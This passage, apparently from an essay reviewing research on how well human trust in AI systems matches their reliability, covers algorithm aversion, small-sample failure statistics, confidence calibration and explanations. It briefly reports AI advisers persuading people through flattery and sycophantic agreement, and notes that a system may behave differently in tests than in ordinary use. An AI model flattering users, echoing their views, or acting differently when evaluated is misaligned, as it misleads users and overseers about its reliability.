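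Parents who saw less reasonable mistakes lowered their estimate of the chatbot's performance 80 per cent more than those who saw more reasonable ones, even though other parents had rated the answers equally useless. They were also less likely to choose a link to the chatbot afterwards (39 per cent compared with 49 per cent). Of these parents, 1.3 per cent went on to use it, compared with 3.3 per cent of the others, a difference of only about nine people.

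*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people revise their expectations of a language model after seeing one of its answers. People estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one, particularly if the question was easy.

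A more capable model can therefore give people worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user might correctly use the first model only for arithmetic. After seeing the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, she would naturally trust it with all three subjects. If she asked it equal numbers of questions on each, it would get a third of them wrong, while the first model would make no mistakes on the arithmetic she gave it.

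They tested for this effect in eight real models, using software trained on the survey to stand in for human judges. A model scored higher when the simulated judges were confident in its right answers and doubted its wrong ones. GPT-4 scored best for a user who would rely on a model at 50 per cent confidence or more. It scored worst for a user who required 99 per cent, because its errors came where people didn't expect them. But at that level all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, so the reversal was very slight. The models are also old now. The calculus example is evidence that such a reversal can happen, but these scores are weaker evidence that it matters in practice.

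People may expect AI to make the same choices as humans, as well as to have the same abilities. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what an AI would choose, and their predictions were much closer to human choices than to the AI's.

### Experience of the task

People who know a task well tend to be confident in their own judgement, so they rely less on advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, with advice from either an algorithm or people. The public relied more on the algorithm's advice than on people's. The professionals relied little on advice from either source.

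With human advice, the professionals and the public made about equally accurate forecasts. With algorithmic advice, the professionals were less accurate than the public, and Logg and colleagues conclude that this was because the professionals ignored the algorithm. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it rests on three events. One was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice put the chance at 12 per cent, but a government imposed sanctions two days before the deadline.

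The researchers scored forecasts on a scale of error from 0 to 2. By their figures, the advice averaged 0.68 over the three events, which is worse than the 0.50 from answering "50 per cent" every time. That may have been bad luck, but it makes these events a poor test of whether the professionals should have followed the advice. The groups also differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men. The experiment does clearly show that the professionals adjusted their forecasts less than the other group did.

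Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, compared doctors' beliefs with the estimates Bayes' rule would give, so lucky or unlucky outcomes did not affect the comparison. They gave 372 Danish general practitioners descriptions of six invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, saw a test result and estimated it again. For some doctors the result came from a dipstick, a urine test strip they use all the time. For the others it came from a hypothetical AI tool that analysed the patient's medical records. The researchers told the doctors that the test they saw had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 60 per cent, which were the same for both tests.

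Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41 per cent) less after an AI result. The AI average combines two different groups. Among doctors with the AI tool, 34.1 per cent largely ignored it, changing their estimates by less than three points for most patients, while only 6.7 per cent of those with the dipstick did the same. The doctors who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick.

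They still misread its negative results. With these accuracy figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2) and a negative result cuts them to a third (0.2 ÷ 0.6), so a negative result is more informative. The table applies the researchers' estimates for all the doctors to a patient who has a 50 per cent chance of infection before the result.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
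|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Doctors with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Doctors with the AI tool | 65% | 35% |

The doctors came very close to Bayes' rule with the dipstick, but with the AI they moved their estimates 15 points in either direction, as if a positive and a negative result were equally informative. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training. Medical schools teach that a negative result on this dipstick is good for ruling out an infection, so doctors can apply the rule without working it out. They had no such rule for the AI and did not get one from its sensitivity and specificity figures. Their skill with the dipstick evidently came from experience with that test and did not extend to a new tool with the same figures.

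The error affected treatment. Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 38 per cent less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick test.

By the experiment's rules, the doctors were wrong to discount the AI, since it was as accurate as the dipstick. But a doctor who has used a dipstick hundreds of times knows from experience how well it performs, and she had only the researchers' word for the AI's accuracy. Someone who has heard many exaggerated claims for new software might reasonably expect less than the stated 80 per cent. Huang and colleagues reply that the doctors did pay attention to the figures, and changed their judgements more when the stated accuracy was higher. The doctors could have done this without fully believing the figures, and some said they didn't fully believe them, including one who wrote, "I don't trust AI yet".

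The researchers linked the answers to national records to find out which doctors ignored the AI. Age, sex, prescribing habits and familiarity with generative AI made no clear difference. Doctors who used the tool tended to work in clinics with more email and video consultations. They also more often mentioned that it drew on data they didn't have, while doctors who ignored it more often mentioned scepticism or a lack of transparency.

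Doctors can also give an AI's evidence too much weight by counting it twice. In a second part of the experiment, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the two always agreed. Some doctors learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and others that it had not. If a positive AI result doubles the odds and an independent positive dipstick multiplies them by 1.4, together they raise a 50 per cent chance to 74 per cent. If the AI has already used the dipstick result, seeing it again adds little or nothing, and the chance should stay near 67 per cent.

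The doctors changed their estimates equally whether or not the results overlapped, despite a reminder on every screen. By Bayes' rule, those with overlapping results should have changed their estimates by 7.3 points less on average. The AI had already used the dipstick result, but for patients with weak symptoms, doctors prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they saw a positive dipstick result beside a positive AI result as when they saw the AI result alone.

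More than three quarters of them said it was important to see the dipstick result separately. Showing it separately would make the tool more transparent, but it would also encourage double counting. Hiding the result would prevent this, but they would then be unable to check how the AI had used it.

The doctors encountered the AI only once and never learned whether it was right. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in which radiologists rejected an AI's information less often as they received more feedback, though they still rejected some of it. Expertise in a task may therefore make people slow to accept a system without preventing them from learning about it.

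### Familiarity with AI in general

General knowledge of AI has less consistent effects. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire expected the assistant to be more accurate. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* cites a study of medical AI in which general digital literacy raised trust, but AI literacy lowered it because people knew more about the risks. In a survey that questioned people twice in the United States, Spain and Chile, AI literacy affected trust in news written by AI only through people's attitudes.

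None of these results shows whether AI-literate people judge AI more accurately. The optimism that Biswas and colleagues found would have helped participants with the picture questions, where the assistant was usually right, and harmed them with grammar, where it was usually wrong. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* proposes that novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. This could explain the conflicting results, since studies of novices would then get different results from studies of heavy users. It would also fit the finding by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues that people who feel familiar with AI trust it much more.

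Overconfidence among AI users is better documented. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments from 2025. People answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, with or without AI, then estimated how well they had done, earning extra money for accurate estimates. Those who used AI overestimated their performance, and AI literacy didn't prevent this. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that such literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI.

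PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* adds that strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts. People using the AI also scored lower than the AI did alone, because they sometimes accepted its mistakes and sometimes overrode its correct answers. Their inflated estimates could mean that they overrated the AI, themselves or their ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. An estimate of joint performance can't show which of these happened, and each would need a different remedy.

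Researchers often measure AI literacy by asking people how much they know, but these self-ratings may be a poor measure. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a workshop on using language models for a science task. Students' ratings of their own knowledge and habits did not predict how carefully they used the model or how well they did. The workshop improved their behaviour but hardly changed their ratings, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have concluded that it barely worked. No single rating changed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

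## What the truster sees the system do

Anna and Ben would have come close to agreement if they had watched the system answer a hundred questions. But using a system for a long time isn't always enough to judge it, because a truster sees only part of what it does. Zhu and colleagues name this as another source of the gap between trust and trustworthiness. It affects even people who pay close attention and remember every result.

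### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses on average, and one use has no bearing on the next. Each use has a 0.999 chance of going well, so the chance of 100 good uses in a row is

0.999^100 = 0.905

If a system fails once in every 1,000 uses, about 90 per cent of people who use it 100 times never see it fail. Another 9 per cent see exactly one failure, which makes the failure rate look like 1 in 100, ten times the true rate. No one can observe the true rate in 100 uses, because that would mean seeing a tenth of a failure. The system therefore looks perfect to most of these users and much less reliable than it is to the rest, though none of them has reasoned badly.

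Now take a truster who has had 100 good uses and wants to know how bad the system could still be. If it fails with probability p, the chance of a record like hers is (1 − p)^100. At 95 per cent confidence, she can reject every value of p that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value she can't reject comes from

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/100) = 0.9705

p = 0.0295

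Her record is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 per cent, about thirty times the true one. The rule of three is a shortcut that gives nearly the same limit, about 3 ÷ n after n uses without a failure. It works because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when the failure rate p is small.

| Uses | Share of users who see no failure, if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) |
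|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 26% |
| 100 | 90% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

A truster who has seen no failures also can't easily tell a good system from a worse one. If a system fails once in 100 uses, 37 per cent of the people who use it 100 times will see no failure. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure, which at ten a day is more than a year of working days. A truster can be confident sooner only if she has other evidence, such as a large test or a well-founded prior.

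### Seeing the wrong cases

These figures assume that the truster's 100 uses are typical of her future uses and that she would notice a failure. If 95 of her questions were routine and 5 were hard, five successes on the hard ones are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent on hard questions.

Language models make this problem worse because their abilities are uneven. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* cites a 2023 study that coined the term "jagged technological frontier" for the way GPT-4 did well at some tasks and poorly at others that seemed similar. On tasks that GPT-4 did poorly, management consultants could do worse with it than without it. Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4, but a user of any unevenly skilled system can see it succeed many times at one task and learn little about how well it does a similar one.

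A system may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, in which case even thousands of good test results could mislead.

The truster doesn't notice some failures that happen in front of her. If she checks only 20 of her 100 answers and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3 to 14 per cent, because she has learned nothing from the other 80. Even when she checks, she may miss errors. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites research in which non-experts often accepted a system's wrong labels as valid, and so thought the system more accurate than it was.

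Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much people's trust depends on finding out about an adviser's errors. People answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, right or wrong. They varied how often it argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, then checked whether it could talk people out of their own answer in the fifth.

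In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one that each student had answered most confidently and correctly. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, and half had not. Among those who conversed with the adviser, the shares who gave up their right answer were:

| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
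|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times out of four | 21% | 48% |

Students who received feedback had learned whom to believe. Those who didn't followed an adviser that had always been wrong at least as readily as one that had always been right (the 10-point difference could easily be chance). Students who had watched the adviser succeed four times did worst. Their trust matched its record, but the record was short and the fifth case was different. By the calculation above, four successes are compatible with a failure rate of more than 50 per cent.

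Students without feedback had some sense of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But this vague suspicion evidently wasn't enough to change what they did, because on the final question the two advisers persuaded them about equally often, 90 and 89 per cent of the time.

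People were better at resisting false claims about things they knew. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were initially 90 per cent sure of an answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to give it up for a true claim than for a false one. For people who were 50 per cent sure, the difference was about one point. So a truster will tend to catch a system's errors on subjects she understands but miss them where she needs its help.

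### Giving up on an algorithm after an error

Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the model make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines how seeing mistakes affects people's choices. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on the future forecasts of an algorithm or of a less accurate human. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

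It can be reasonable to lose confidence faster in the algorithm than in a person. A person who makes a mistake may be more careful next time, whereas a program with a fault will repeat it whenever the same case comes up. A truster who expects a lot of a system should also react more strongly to its errors than to its successes. Anna's first estimate, for example, would fall by about 4 points after one wrong answer but barely rise after a right one. But neither argument justifies those participants' choice of the human, because they had already seen the algorithm do better.

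People are more forgiving if they have some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same three researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting people adjust forecasts addresses under-use, but it doesn't help them judge an algorithm's quality, since it might make a bad algorithm more attractive too.

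Having people correct a system's errors can lower their trust in it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) describes an experiment with software that detected things in images. People who corrected its mistakes trusted it less than people who only watched, perhaps because correcting the mistakes made them more noticeable. The researchers also made the software more accurate over time for some participants and less accurate for others, but they detected no effect on trust.

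Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment was a partial test of algorithm aversion with a language model. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. After four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded people on the final question 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent after two right and two wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors therefore reduced trust in GPT-5 much more than trust in human advisers, as Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation implies. But GPT-5 was still at least as persuasive as a human adviser with the same mixed record.

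The comparison isn't clean. The researchers called both advisers "an advisor", and half of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long as the human ones, and its arguments may have been better. So there is evidence that people lose trust more steeply after a language model's errors than after a human's, but not that they prefer an inferior human adviser to a language model.

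People may not trust an AI more after seeing it succeed. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. People trusted the adviser less after the mistake, but didn't trust the AI more for catching it. They may have been right not to, since one catch is weak evidence that an AI is generally reliable. They were less cautious in judging the adviser, whom they trusted less after a single error that never reached the final schedule.

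### Stated and observed accuracy

A truster often has a published accuracy figure as well as her own experience. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) separately varied a model's stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy people observed in practice. They measured how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and how much people said they trusted it. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on observed accuracy. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* cites a similar result, in which a high stated accuracy raised trust at first but mattered less once people had experienced a lower accuracy.

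Users have good reason to trust their own experience over a published accuracy figure only if they have seen enough cases. Suppose a developer says a model is 90 per cent accurate, and a user sees it get 16 of 20 cases right. If the developer's figure were correct, a result at least that bad would happen about 13 per cent of the time, so she has little reason to doubt it. If the model gets only 14 right, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, and she should suspect that the figure doesn't apply to her cases. The results differ by only two answers, and few people could tell without calculating that they support different conclusions.

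Stating a system's accuracy can also raise people's trust in it even when the figure is low. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with the help of a model. They trusted its predictions more when they were told its accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was only 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. Explaining the 50 per cent figure in terms of frequencies removed almost all of this effect. The explanation seems to have led people to think about what the figure meant.

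*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's stated accuracy, but did not necessarily improve how they relied on the system.

People's trust also tends to depend more on their experience with a system and its overall accuracy than on its confidence scores for individual answers. Rechkemmer and Yin found in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022) that this was especially true after people had seen a model perform, though its confidence still affected how accurate they believed it to be. The scores' weaker influence is unfortunate, because an overall accuracy figure can't show which individual answers are wrong.

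These experiments on stated accuracy used predictive models, not chatbots. Jones and colleagues note that earlier research on persuasion by language models had not systematically varied stated or observed accuracy. They varied observed accuracy in their own experiments and confirmed that accuracy matters when people can observe it.

### Easy errors and early errors

Two systems with the same error rate can make different impressions. People in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed a problem that people find easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Papenmeier and colleagues, whose participants judged a predictive model less accurate if its errors fell on tasks described as "easy".

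Anthis and colleagues tested whether such errors also make people use a system less. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The rules made it best to bid exactly what the chance was worth.

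The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Easy errors did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more. One reason the bids were so close may be that the hard tasks weren't very hard. The most complex diagram had seven boxes and one fork, so failing to draw it may have looked almost as foolish as failing to draw three boxes in a row. Anthis and colleagues suggest another reason, that both patterns of errors were equally easy to learn. People rely on calculators, whose abilities are nothing like a person's, because they know what to expect.

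The number of errors had a clear effect, but a small one:

| Failures seen out of ten | Average bid | Value of the chance at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows what the tool would be worth, given the prize, to someone who expects it to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration. Between the first row and the last, this value falls by 20 cents, but the bids fall by only 6. Participants may have expected less success than they had seen, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool, and cautious people bid low. Both factors would lower all three bids, so they don't obviously explain why the bids differ so little. Participants noticed that the tool was worse but reacted too weakly, even though they had seen a summary of the error rate. Biswas and colleagues' participants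 reacted in much the same way.

The order in which people see a system's errors affects their trust, though it shouldn't if they simply count the errors and the system stays the same. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) reports earlier work by the same researchers, in which good and bad first impressions affected how much people relied on a system and how they thought it worked. A bad start can also lead someone to stop observing the system early, as Ben did.

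People seem to have a favourable impression of language models before seeing them do anything. GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, when it had no record. After it had given four right answers, it persuaded 90 per cent, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models mostly begins high and falls with evidence of error. The evidence that a good record adds nothing is weaker, because GPT-5 argued for true answers more often in the first conversation than in the last. One comparison that corrected for this found that a good record raised its success rate from 74 to 90 per cent, but another correction left the increase uncertain.

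When an AI system starts out helpful, people can keep relying on it after its answers become wrong. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about short videos in three rounds of three questions. Some had an AI assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third. Participants could check any answer by watching the video. In the third round, people with the assistant who had watched the relevant part did only 5 to 9 percentage points worse than people without AI. Those who hadn't watched it got only about 20 per cent right, roughly 30 points worse than people who hadn't watched it and had no AI.

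Six good answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent, so the first two rounds were a poor reason to stop checking. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the good start, because no group had an assistant that was wrong from the beginning. Participants may have believed the assistant they used because they believe such assistants in general.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

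Systems that overstate their confidence would do less harm if users learned to discount it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do this. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then said which colour was most common and gave a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

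The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores differed. They were reasonable in one group, too high in another, and too low in a third. In the fourth group they were reversed, so the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
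| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model of how a person translates the AI's stated confidence, c, into an estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI and w is her sensitivity to its scores. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 accepts every score as stated. Participants began with averages of about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so when the AI was unsure, a typical person trusted it more than its score indicated, treating a stated 50 per cent as 65 per cent and a stated 20 per cent as 41 per cent.

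After each trial, the person changes b and w in proportion to her error. Suppose the AI states 80 per cent, she treats this as 83 per cent, and the AI turns out to be wrong. Her error is 0 − 0.83 = −0.83. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.1, b falls to 0.52 and w to 0.58, and she will treat the next 80 per cent as 79. Many small corrections like this can undo a steady bias in either direction.

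Reversed scores are harder because w has to fall below zero. Among people shown reversed scores, 44 per cent were still at or below 60 per cent accuracy in the last twenty trials, compared with less than 15 per cent in the other groups. Their sensitivity to the scores had dropped to about zero, so they had learned to ignore the scores but not to invert them.

Participants had ideal conditions for this learning. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge could have been correct 97 per cent of the time, and feedback came after every trial. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a subtler bias without feedback. People guessed which city a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was always 70 per cent accurate but whose average confidence differed between groups:

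| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 29 per cent of people with the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident, and 26 per cent of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Most thought the confidence scores were about right. Even with feedback, they would have struggled to see the bias, because observed accuracy varies by chance. For an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, a 10-point difference exceeds two standard errors only after about 84 cases (2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n) = 0.1).

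In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three quarters now described the bias correctly, though they had just read about it. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before. They started to reject good advice, and their results with the AI did not improve. To correct for a biased confidence score, a truster has to judge the score separately from the answers, and these participants let their doubts about the score lower their trust in the answers.

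### When the truster's own choices shape the evidence

Feedback can also fail if what people see depends on what they do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient had recovered.

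Participants gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients with the "high" label and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the others. The label seemed to predict recovery, although the difference arose only because the physicians had treated the "highly sensitive" group more often. To detect the error, they had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Their rating was nearly perfect for the other group, in which they had often tried both options.

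In the second experiment, the drug was useless, because 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the rest, when the right answer was zero. More variety did not prevent the error, even though these physicians had left most of the less sensitive patients untreated and could have seen that they recovered just as often.

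Real physicians know much more about their patients than the participants did, and Vinas and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to clinics. They also didn't tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, while a physician might reasonably assume somebody had. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the artificial setting. If a hospital gives less care to patients whom an AI marks as unlikely to benefit, those patients will do worse and the AI's predictions will appear correct.

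### Fluent, confident and agreeable answers

When trusters can't check an answer, they have to go by how it looks. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so fluency is a poor guide to whether they are right. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some students received only a one-line hint with the AI's answer, while others could discuss the answer with the AI. The answer to the final question was wrong in both cases. The hint persuaded 17 per cent of students and the conversation 42 per cent. Being able to question the AI made students more likely to accept its wrong answer, even though questioning it might have exposed the mistake.

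The models used mathematics and general principles more often when they argued for true answers, which made these useful signs of accuracy. Neither was associated with greater success in persuading people, but flattery was. When an AI flattered someone in its opening message, its odds of persuading that person were about 2.5 times as high, after the researchers adjusted for how the person had begun the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Flattery isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

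Agreement misleads people in a different way from praise. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to say what its user wants to hear. Suppose a truster is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and judges an AI by whether it agrees with her. An AI that always repeats her opinion will seem 100 per cent accurate, though it is right only 70 per cent of the time, while an AI that is always right will seem only 70 per cent accurate. Jones and colleagues cite evidence that people judge human advisers this way. When participants in a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung got no feedback, they trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works well only for people who are usually right.

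References can also raise trust without making an answer more accurate. Møller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and Aral in which links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results, even when those references were wrong or invented. A link is a relevant cue only if it leads to a source that supports the answer, and a reader has to open it to check.

Seeing an answer can change whether people feel able to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

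In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult an AI declined 6 per cent. In another, where the advice appeared unrequested, the share of questions declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without, but the share of correct answers was 10 per cent with AI and 28 per cent without. Marcoccia and colleagues cite similar results from Shaw and Nave, whose participants became less accurate but more confident when they consulted an AI that made errors.

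Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was bad. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has good reason to expect another right answer, and the stronger models the researchers tried often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments show what happens when people meet an unusual weakness in a system, but not how often they meet one.

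Financial incentives helped somewhat. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. They consulted the AI less when they had the choice and gave more correct answers, but still rarely declined. Under those rules, answering makes money on average whenever a person has a better than even chance of being right. Participants with the AI available and money at stake put their confidence at 74 out of 100, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but they were correct only 17 per cent of the time.

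## What explanations different people expect

People also judge a system by whether it gives the kind of evidence they expect. Suppose a patient believes that four in five good diagnostic systems give reasons for their answers, but only one in five bad ones do. She thinks a new system is as likely to be good as bad. If it gives reasons, then by Bayes' rule her estimate of the chance that it is good rises to 80 per cent before she has even read them. If it gives none, her estimate falls to 20 per cent. But if good and bad systems in fact give reasons equally often, her estimate should have stayed at 50 per cent.

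Zhu and colleagues count such preferences and expectations among their four sources of the gap. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) describes an experiment that comes close to isolating their effect. In it, 320 people rated two imaginary uses of AI, one for setting prison sentences and one for planning meals. In some descriptions, anyone who examined the model could understand exactly why it made a decision, and in others this was impossible. Some included a promise of information about how developers had trained and tested the model. Trust ratings were higher for models that people could supposedly understand and for those that came with the promised information. Nobody saw a model, an explanation or a test result, so the promise alone was enough to raise trust, and a developer can make the same promise about a poor system.

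Whether people are mistaken to rate a system as less trustworthy for giving no reasons depends on what they want the reasons for. A rejected job applicant may want them to challenge the decision. Giving reasons is then one of her standards, and on Schlicker and colleagues' account, a system that gives none really is less trustworthy for her. She is mistaken only if she also takes the missing reasons as a cue that the system's answers are inaccurate.

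### What each kind of truster can check

Zhu and colleagues distinguish six types of truster and describe what algorithm experts, system developers and the public can assess. The other entries in the table are inferences from people's roles.

| Truster | What they can check | What they are likely to want |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm developers | The algorithm and any mathematical guarantees | Technical detail |
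| System developers, who build products around an algorithm | How the algorithm and data work in outline, but not so easily their quality or bias | Test results for the parts they did not build |
| Professional users, such as doctors | Answers in their own cases | Reasons they can weigh and pass on |
| People affected by a decision | Facts about themselves | Grounds for accepting or challenging the decision |
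| Regulators and certifiers | Records, tests and working practices | Proof that the system meets the rules, and a person who answers for it |
| The general public | Very little directly | A general idea of how such systems work and what safeguards exist |

Zhu and colleagues separate evidence about the product, such as a test for bias, from evidence about the process, such as who reviewed the design. They recommend product evidence for properties that developers can define and measure, and process evidence for the rest. They also advise developers to consider how much time people have to examine the evidence, and to let third parties examine it for those who can't.

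Evidence that helps one person decide whether to trust an AI system may be useless to another. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) gives the example of a system that estimates an 87 per cent probability that a lump in a patient's lung is cancer. The radiologist also receives a heat map of the parts of the scan that influenced the result, but she can't answer when her patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer. Ankolekar suggests that patients mostly need information that doesn't require a description of the algorithm: what the system recommends, what its confidence means in practice, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are.

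The law doesn't settle what explanation each person should get. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give the people affected clear and meaningful explanations, but Ankolekar points out that the Act doesn't define "meaningful". The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has safeguards for decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Doctors usually make the final decision, which is meant to protect patients but may weaken their claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

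Much of the research has paid little attention to these differences. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 discussed it in connection with transparency or explainability, and many assumed that explaining a system builds trust. Most of the papers did not examine whether users could understand the explanations, and few examined whether the explanations were accurate.

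### Why this and not that

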